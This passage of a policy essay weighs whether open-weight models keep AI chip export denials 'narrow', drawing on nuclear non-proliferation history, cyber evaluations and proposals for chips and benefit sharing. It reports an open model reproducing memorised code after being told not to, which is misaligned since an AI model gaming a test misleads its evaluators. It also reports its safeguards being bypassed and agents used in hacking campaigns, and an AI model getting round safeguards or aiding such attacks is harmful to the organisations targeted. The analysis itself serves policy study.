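Gomes stresses that a country running someone else's model has not gained the ability to train, adapt or align models for its own institutions and languages. Dennis and colleagues call this ability technological self-determination, meaning that a people can develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own values and needs, without undue outside control. They treat it as a reason for sharing AI that is separate from economic growth.

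Gomes overstates the point about adaptation, since T-Bank turned Qwen into a good Russian model at modest cost. But the bank's engineers accepted Alibaba's choices about the original training data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that users of an open model can keep the profits they earn with it, but without large amounts of computing power they can play little part in building the most advanced models and put little competitive pressure on the companies that do.

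How much influence over AI a state loses depends on what it would have done with full access. Haiti was never going to train a frontier model, but India or Russia might have tried, and the denial takes that option from them. It is less clear how much of that loss falls on ordinary people, since a national model could reflect what Iranians want from AI or only what their government wants them to read. Influence over the technology is not one of the everyday uses that a narrow denial is supposed to spare, so losing it does not make the denial broad. It is a separate loss, which defenders of the policy should acknowledge rather than obscure with the word "narrow".

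### Where the controls reach ordinary chips

All these replies assume that the excluded state can buy chips to run its models on. Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba mostly cannot legally buy even ordinary servers, so none of the replies supports the claim in their case. For these states, the second term in the formula is the value of open models on old, smuggled or Chinese hardware.

Anyone who claims that a clinic in Tehran keeps the ordinary benefits of AI has to consider all the restrictions together, because the clinic needs a server whatever the reason for the ban. Defenders might answer that governments imposed these sanctions over wars and weapons, so their effects should not count against a policy on AI. That is a reasonable point about motives, but the sanctions still limit what the clinic can use.

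The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would extend the problem to any country that did not join. Such a country could have copies of every published open model and still gradually lose the means to run them as its computers wore out.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear technology since the 1950s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to help one another do so. Defenders of a narrow denial of AI want much the same division between dangerous and ordinary uses, but they have so far offered no counterpart to Article IV.

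The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its export guidelines are compatible with that promise, keeping civilian trade from contributing to weapons without unjustly hindering peaceful cooperation. Many developing countries disagree, arguing that the limits on uranium enrichment technology deny them part of what Article IV grants.

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme shows how a written exemption can work. In December 2006 the UN Security Council banned supplies for Iran's enrichment programme but exempted fuel assemblies and equipment for light-water reactors, the type that Russia was building at Bushehr. Russia delivered the fuel, and the plant has supplied electricity since 2011. Iran never accepted the arrangement, saying that it could not rely on foreigners for fuel. The AI equivalent would be to deny a state the means to train models but let it run them, and there is much the same argument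 over whether a state needs to shape models or only use them.

India, which never signed the treaty, had no claim under Article IV. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel the Tarapur power station near Mumbai throughout its life, but it stopped after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Congress tightened the law. France took over the supply in the early 1980s. India's other reactors depended on domestic uranium, and by 2008, when the suppliers made an exception for India, a shortage had cut them to around half their capacity. Most Indians hardly noticed, because nuclear plants produced only about 3 per cent of the country's electricity and coal supplied most of the rest. Coal limited the harm from denial, and open models have the same role in the argument about AI.

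To make supply more certain, the IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The bank received its uranium in 2019 and holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for one full load of a large reactor. Donors paid about $150 million for it. A member state with a clean record with the inspectors can buy from the bank if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons, and it does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

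### What an equivalent for AI would contain

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI often borrow from this history. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. The benefits compensate members for accepting the restrictions. Poorer members could choose between subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting them, money and "dedicated inference capacity". The last option comes close to guaranteeing chips for ordinary use.

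Other drafts contain weaker commitments. Article VII of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) commits the parties to work in good faith towards measures that would distribute AI's benefits globally. It recognises no right to those benefits and specifies no quantity or supplier, so a ministry could not use it to obtain any servers.

Several proposals focus on access to models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that companies neglect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that participating states train a frontier model together. They could then offer access over the internet, or give the weights to a licensed organisation in each country to run the model for people there.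 If the weights were held locally, a foreign government could not suddenly shut off the service.

For hardware, Dennis and colleagues discuss shared pools of computing power and subsidies for developers in poor countries. They see a provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access at any time as an advantage of cloud computing, but a recipient would fear that ability. To address that concern, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres for fine-tuning and inference, with development banks sharing the cost for poorer countries. It also recommends open standards and contract terms that let users move their work and weights elsewhere.

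Most of these plans reward members or partners, partly for strategic reasons. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, advises the American government to support access to useful AI applications abroad so that fewer countries want frontier computing power of their own. That logic could extend to excluded states, since a government whose clinics and schools have what they need has one less argument for building a large cluster. But a club that offers access as a reward for joining will hesitate to give it to outsiders.

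If suppliers did want to guarantee ordinary use to outsiders, they could combine three measures:

- **A written exemption** would let excluded states buy a set number of inference-grade chips for each million people. The chatbot for ten million users implies about 135 H100-class chips per million. Sanctions law already exempts food and medicine, and the Iranian experience with those exemptions is a warning, because many banks refuse to handle even permitted payments.
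- **A protected store of weights** would keep tested copies of open models outside the control of any one government. It would need a rule for adding new models, such as the best suitable release of the previous year, or its contents would soon be out of date.
- **A guaranteed supplier** would sell the permitted chips when ordinary sellers refused. At $40 million to $70 million, the chips for ten million users would cost less than half of what donors gave for the whole fuel bank.

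The exemption would work better for small countries than for large ones. Iran has roughly 90 million people, so the same ratio would give it about 12,000 chips. Those chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in ten days if they were in one well-connected cluster. Suppliers would probably insist that a country of that size keep the chips in several places and admit inspectors, as Iran had to do with its nuclear material.

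### Fuel runs out and weights do not

A reactor uses up its fuel, and operators replace part of it every year or two, so the supplier can refuse the next delivery if a state breaks the rules. But a country that has copied a model never needs another delivery of it, and nobody could take the copy back. One copy in the store could serve every country at almost no cost.

This permanence benefits the recipient but creates a problem for the supplier. O'Keefe wants shared benefits to empower the states that receive them and to survive a recipient's defection, and he warns against arrangements that would let a state leave the club and keep its chips and weights. A hosted service passes his test because the provider can switch it off, but it puts the recipient in the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

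Suppliers could avoid this dilemma for ordinary uses by stocking the store only with models that are already public. A state that broke the rules would then gain only models it could have downloaded anyway. Suppliers could open the store to everybody without conditions and attach their conditions to the chips.

Model weights also become obsolete. The uranium that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 will power a reactor as well as new uranium would, but a language model from 2019 is now of little use. Chips become obsolete too, so a stockpile of spare accelerators would lose most of its value within a few years. Instead of stockpiling chips, suppliers could guarantee a right to buy current inference chips.

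Permitted and denied uses are also easier to separate for uranium than for AI chips. Reactor fuel typically contains up to 5 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, weapons need around 90 per cent, and getting from one to the other takes an enrichment plant that inspectors can look for. The chips that run a chatbot can also train a model if the owner has enough of them. O'Keefe calls the comparison with enriched uranium imperfect because AI chips have far more harmless uses. Refusing a country AI chips deprives its people of whatever they would have used them for, while they lose almost nothing if it is refused highly enriched uranium.

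### When the claim holds

Open models keep a denial narrow if four conditions hold:

- Suppliers let the state buy enough chips to serve its people, and raise the number as people use AI more.
- Developers go on publishing good models, or the frontier itself stops moving, as it would under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.
- The governments that withhold chips do not also obstruct the publication and downloading of open models.
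- Most of what ordinary people gain from AI comes from tasks that modest hardware can handle.

The middle states under the Diffusion Framework would have met all four conditions in 2026. Their chip allowances would have provided many times the computing power needed to run the plain chatbot, but would have become too small if agents took over much of the work.

Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo only partly meet the first condition, because they can buy enough hardware for a hospital but not for a national service. Poverty and missing infrastructure currently harm people there much more than the chip rules do. An exemption for a few hundred chips would make the denial close to narrow for these three countries, at very little risk to the suppliers.

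Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba fail the first condition outright, though Russian companies have worked around it for now. States outside a future club would also fail it under the treaty as drafted. A supplier would have to change what it sells before it could call its denial narrow for either group.

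## What denial still achieves when open models are available

If open models keep an excluded state's clinics running almost as before, they may do the same for its army and secret police. Whether that defeats a denial depends on the suppliers' aims, because open models interfere with some aims much more than others. Suppliers may want to stop a hostile state from using AI in dangerous ways, preserve their own lead, prevent anyone from training still more powerful systems, or pressure a government to change its behaviour.

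### Cyberattack and other hazards

The best public evidence on dangerous uses concerns cyberattacks. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the July 2026 test of Kimi K3 mentioned earlier. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the fuller results. ExploitBench, the part of the test based on browser flaws, scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over the simulated company network.

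| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that let the model run code of its choice (of 41) | 0 | 0 | about 20 |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3 was far behind, but it took over the simulated network completely once. The institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone first gave it access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so most real networks would be harder to take over.

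AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* expresses such results as a lag in months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on 70 short tasks and by nearly seven on the simulated network, but AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

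Z.ai's GLM-5.3 overtook K3 within weeks. Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. GLM-5.3 still trailed the summer's best closed models, which had succeeded on about half the flaws in the July test, though the conditions may have differed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the American standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, put the lag at around four months.

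The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, also reports that in separate tests GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. Some test scores may therefore overstate what the model can work out for itself.

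Safeguards on a downloaded model offer little protection, because whoever holds the weights can remove them and no developer monitors how the model is used. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone altered the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if governments distrust open models, but Irregular, which tested the same model independently, met no refusals.

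Criminals are already using open models. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that a tool running on a DeepSeek model helped someone break into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026. Neither case shows that the attacks would have failed without the model.

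Hackers also use closed models. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But Anthropic detected the campaign and made it public, which it could not have done if the group had been running its own copy of an open model.

The public evidence on open models is thinner for biological weapons. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model and of the level at which the company would have restricted it. Open models have improved much since then. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models would soon be able to do real harm in biology as well as in hacking.

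### What Russian and Iranian forces have done

The clearest documented case of a sanctioned state's military using an open-weight model dates from July 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware, emailed to Ukrainian officials, that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands and then ran them. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through the online service of Hugging Face, an American company that could in principle have cut off its access. The commands collected documents and information about the computer, which the group's programmers could easily have arranged themselves, so the case does not show that the model gave them a new capability.

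AI has had a more direct role in Russian drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a strike drone, the V2U, that searches for targets by itself using an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computing module sold for robots. The module is far below every limit in the AI-chip rules, so denial aimed only at frontier training would not cover it. Such a drone relies on image recognition, and developers have published good image-recognition models for years. It would be natural for Russian engineers to start from one of them, but that is an inference.

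The documented Iranian cases involve closed models. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that hackers linked to the Revolutionary Guards had used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among the state-backed hackers it had identified. Neither company offers these services in Iran. Iranian commanders have also claimed that their missiles and drones use AI, but have given outsiders no way to check.

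Iran's armed forces probably also run downloaded models, because they have shown interest and it would be easy. There is no public proof, but that is weak evidence against such use, because it would leave no trace with any developer. Chinese military researchers have been more open about their work. In 2024 Reuters reported on a paper in which they described adapting a version of Meta's Llama to answer questions about military intelligence.

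### How much computing a hostile use needs

Hacking is a partial exception to the argument, made by defenders of denial, that large-scale use still needs many chips. AISI allowed each attack on its simulated network up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' prices. Kumari reports that building an attack from two known flaws with a smaller version of GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic's researchers $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention.

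The 1,350 H100-class chips that would serve a chatbot to ten million people could generate 50 billion tokens a day with a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Even if the model had to generate all 100 million tokens used in an attack, those chips could support 500 attacks a day. The real number would be higher, because agents mostly reread text they have already processed.

Surveillance of text needs even less computing power. If ten million people each sent 50 messages a day of 20 tokens each, a government would have 10 billion tokens a day to read. About 20 Huawei chips could do this at the speed Huawei measured for processing prompts, and a few more would be needed to report the findings. Suppliers who allow a country enough chips to run a national chatbot therefore also allow its government enough to read the population's messages.

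The number of chips matters more when a state wants AI to do the work of a large staff, such as thousands of agents designing weapons components or writing military software. Such work can need many times as many chips as a chatbot, so denial can limit it as long as the state cannot buy that many. But agents working in hospitals and tax offices would need those chips too, so denial could also limit civilian uses.

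### Preserving a lead

An excluded state that downloads its models trails the suppliers by the gap between the best closed model and the best open one, which is about four months on Epoch AI's general index. The state's own shortage of training chips has little effect on that gap. With 100,000 H100s, Sber might have trained a much better GigaChat, but this would have helped only if the new model surpassed Kimi K3, which Sber can download for free. Refusing training chips to Russia or Iran therefore does little to preserve an American lead in models. Refusing them to China does more, because Chinese developers make the best open models.

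A lead in the number of chips is harder to erase. If two countries have the same model, the one with 50 times as many accelerators can run 50 times as many agents. This advantage would grow as agents took over more work. But it comes from chips used to run models, and a narrow denial is supposed to leave the excluded state enough of those. A supplier that wants to keep this lead has to broaden the denial somewhat.

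Even a lead of a few months can help defenders. AISI describes the lag as time for those with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic used the time after April 2026 to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Finding a flaw protects a machine only once someone installs the repair. Suppose, for illustration, that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months. After four months 25 per cent would still be vulnerable, after seven months 9 per cent, and after ten months 3 per cent. Shortening the lag from ten months to four would therefore leave eight times as many machines exposed when the open model arrives.

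Chip controls account for this head start only to the extent that they slow Chinese developers. Part of it comes from how closed developers release their models, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. The head start also does not extend to everyone. A hospital in Harare was unlikely to be among Anthropic's selected partners, and it may not get a comparable tool until an open developer publishes one. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave a similar reason for releasing GLM-5.3, saying that smaller security teams should have advanced tools too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder.

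### Training the next model

A state that downloads an open model gets the result of a huge computation, but it still needs a large computing cluster to train a more advanced model. Critics answer that fine-tuning and distillation greatly reduce the computing power needed to catch up.

T-Bank's fine-tuning of Qwen cheaply improved the model's Russian but not its mathematics or science. A military could fine-tune a downloaded model in the same way to improve its knowledge of the military's own equipment. This would make the model more useful but would not produce a next-generation model.

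Distillation can transfer reasoning ability as well. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and the smaller model 72.6. When DeepSeek had a model of the same size learn by trial and error, without R1's examples, it scored only 47 per cent. Even if the 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, training on them would have taken about 3×10²¹ operations, a thousandth of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

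The smaller model came close to its teacher but did not surpass it. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond present limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation also requires a better model to learn from. Developers of closed models can try to block distillation of their models, as Anthropic has done, but nobody can stop a state from distilling an open model on its own machines.

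How far Chinese developers have relied on distilling American models is still disputed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, but it treats the claim as unproven. If the claim is correct, chip controls alone cannot keep Chinese open models far behind, because American developers' services are helping them catch up.

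Better training methods also reduce the computing power a state needs. Researchers, several of them from Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. The chatbot's 1,350 chips are about a seventy-fourth of a frontier cluster. If that trend continued and the state kept up with the methods, a little over four years from now those chips could train a model equal to today's frontier models, provided the state used them for nothing else. By then frontier models would have improved further, unless governments had halted their development.

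Denying training compute can therefore keep an excluded state from overtaking the leaders, but it can't keep that state far behind. This matters most to those who, like Scher and colleagues, want to prevent anyone from training a system that could escape human control. The developers closest to such a system are in the United States and China, so Russia or Haiti is not their main concern. Open models do weaken a halt in one respect, because anyone who wanted to break it could start from published weights that took more than the permitted 10²⁴ operations to train. For this reason, the draft treaty sets a lower limit, 10²³ operations, for further training of existing models.

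### Exerting pressure

Denial gives a government a reason to give way if it loses something it values. Open models reduce what its people lose. A supplier cannot claim both that denial hardly hurts the population and that the population's losses will make the government negotiate.

In the earlier invented example, the excluded state might have lost nearly all the ordinary benefits of AI without open models, so open models removed most of the pressure that denial could put on it. The state's loss grew once agents became more valuable, and the pressure would have grown too. A threat to withhold chips may therefore become stronger over the next few years, even if open models keep improving.

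Denying a state advanced computing power can still put pressure on its government's ambitions without harming its clinics. A ruler who wants a national frontier model may mind going without one more than his citizens do. In Russia, though, the embargo has mainly given officials a reason to talk about sovereignty, and there is no sign that it has changed their policy on Ukraine.

Threatening to withdraw closed models also hurts the supplier. After Washington's order of June 2026, the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported concern about the reliability of American AI and an opening for Chinese rivals, though open models had already been gaining users. Once customers have moved to downloaded weights, Washington can no longer threaten them with a shutdown.

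### The dilemma

Suppose open models supply a fraction s of what full access to AI would. If full access would bring ordinary people benefits worth B and allow harm worth H, then

cost of denial to ordinary people = (1 − s) × B

harm that denial prevents = (1 − s) × H

When s rises from 0.6 to 0.9, denial takes away a quarter as much ordinary benefit and prevents a quarter as much harm. Restricting open models lowers s, so denial prevents more harm but also takes away more ordinary benefits. Because the same models serve both ordinary and harmful uses, denial cannot prevent harm without taking away some ordinary benefits, whatever the value of s.

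Denial can escape this dilemma if s differs between uses, so that open models supply most of the benefits and little of the harm. This is already true to some extent, since a model that explains fractions well may be a poor hacker, and s is already close to 1 for such simple tasks. The benefits and harms of agents are harder to separate, because an agent that can repair one hospital's software has much of the skill it would need to attack another hospital. The dilemma hardly affects the effort to prevent still more powerful systems, because that effort targets large clusters, which pupils and nurses do not need.

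### Whether restriction drives users underground

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, doubts that restricting open models would make denial much more effective. He argues that people who lose access without getting a supervised alternative turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware and providers outside Western regulation. In his view, governments would then see less of how people use AI without making it much safer. He would rather let weights circulate and build the safeguards into the chips.

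Gomes supports the argument with a smuggling network that American prosecutors had broken up by December 2025, which moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. At $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,200 chips, enough for almost four national chatbots but only a twentieth of a frontier cluster. The case shows that chips get past the controls, but it also suggests that smuggling on this scale would not get a state to the frontier. To show that restriction fails, he would need to know how much demand moved elsewhere and how much disappeared, which none of his evidence measures.

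Some of his other evidence concerns a different problem. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or knew that staff were using public AI tools their employers had forbidden. These workers were evading an office rule to use closed services that remained generally available, whereas a ministry in an excluded state has to find a new supplier or go without.

The comparison with supervised use is also doubtful. Publishing weights does not keep users such as the Iranian army where regulators can see them, because a copy of Qwen on an army server is as unsupervised as anything on a black market. Gomes admits that the equalising potential of open weights cannot be separated from their risks, and the chip-level safeguards he relies on hardly exist yet. A hostile government might not choose a supervised service even if one were available, although the Chinese hackers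 who used Anthropic's agent did so and were caught.

His argument is more convincing when applied to ordinary users in the middle states. A Brazilian clinic that lost access to American and Chinese open models might rent a less reliable model from an unknown host. This would leave its patients' data less protected without improving anyone's security.

### Releasing only below a danger line

The capability limit that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for open-weight models would not affect tutoring, writing or translation, but it would reduce the benefits of agents.

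Developers have begun to limit the release of their own models' weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights, and Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards easy to bypass. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model in the autumn without publishing the weights at all. A ministry that had built its chatbot on Qwen therefore could not download the best successor.

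China's draft export controls show how hard it is to define dangerous AI in law. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the Chinese authorities proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to their export-control list and ban the export of 14 of them outright. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. Ding and Anderson report that the bans would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks.

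For general models, the draft uses rougher measures. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fall below the size limit regardless of its capabilities. The ranking limit is also an odd safety test, because a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous, though it would suit a government that mainly wanted to protect its lead.

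The draft's effect on open weights is uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Companies could also still sell access to their models online. If officials granted the licences readily, little would change for excluded states. Otherwise, those states could pay for online access to new Chinese models but could not download them. Developers have had to register planned exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, but Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, less than three weeks later.

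### Removing hazardous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of a model. Moonshot did this for hacking in K3.1 Pro, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model. Xiaojian Li, who founded a Chinese AI safety company, told them that removing such material is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

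The best experimental evidence comes from biology. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI, the UK institute and others trained models of about 7 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The models did as well as others on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models given safeguards only at the end of training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

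Filtering training data protects well against an amateur who does not know what to ask. A hostile state has virologists and professional hackers who can supply the missing documents, and it can pay for longer training. Filtering therefore works worst against the users that export controls are mainly meant to stop. It also works less well for hacking than for biology, because a model that understands code well can work out many weaknesses without having read about them. A clinic would usually lose little from filtering, provided the developer did not also remove the virology that a doctor needs.

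### Controlling the hardware in use

Gomes proposes three rules for future chips. Each chip would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on registered machines, so that nobody could secretly copy them. Each chip would also have to check in periodically with a licensing authority or lose some of its capabilities.

Recording large training runs, much as inspectors monitor a reactor, would help keep an excluded state from building a frontier model while still letting it use AI to serve its citizens. Of the proposals, this one best fits a narrow denial. But the arithmetic on a chip is the same whether a question comes from a nurse or an army officer, so chip-level rules cannot easily separate the two. Such rules can limit training and the scale of use, but they do little to control what people ask.

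These controls would also take years to matter because, as Gomes accepts, existing chips would keep working without them. Gomes also accepts that the scheme depends on a very small number of companies, chiefly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Gaming cards and ordinary processors can run smaller models too, so the rules would have to cover that hardware or leave a large gap.

The check-ins would be the hardest part for an excluded state to accept. Gomes would let chips work offline between renewals, and would have regional bodies such as the African Union do the verifying so that rich countries did not control it alone. Nobody could take back the state's copy of the model, but whoever issued the renewals could still refuse one and so slow down the state's chatbot or switch off the machines it ran on. The state might reasonably prefer older chips that needed no renewals, or Chinese ones if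 Beijing did not require them.
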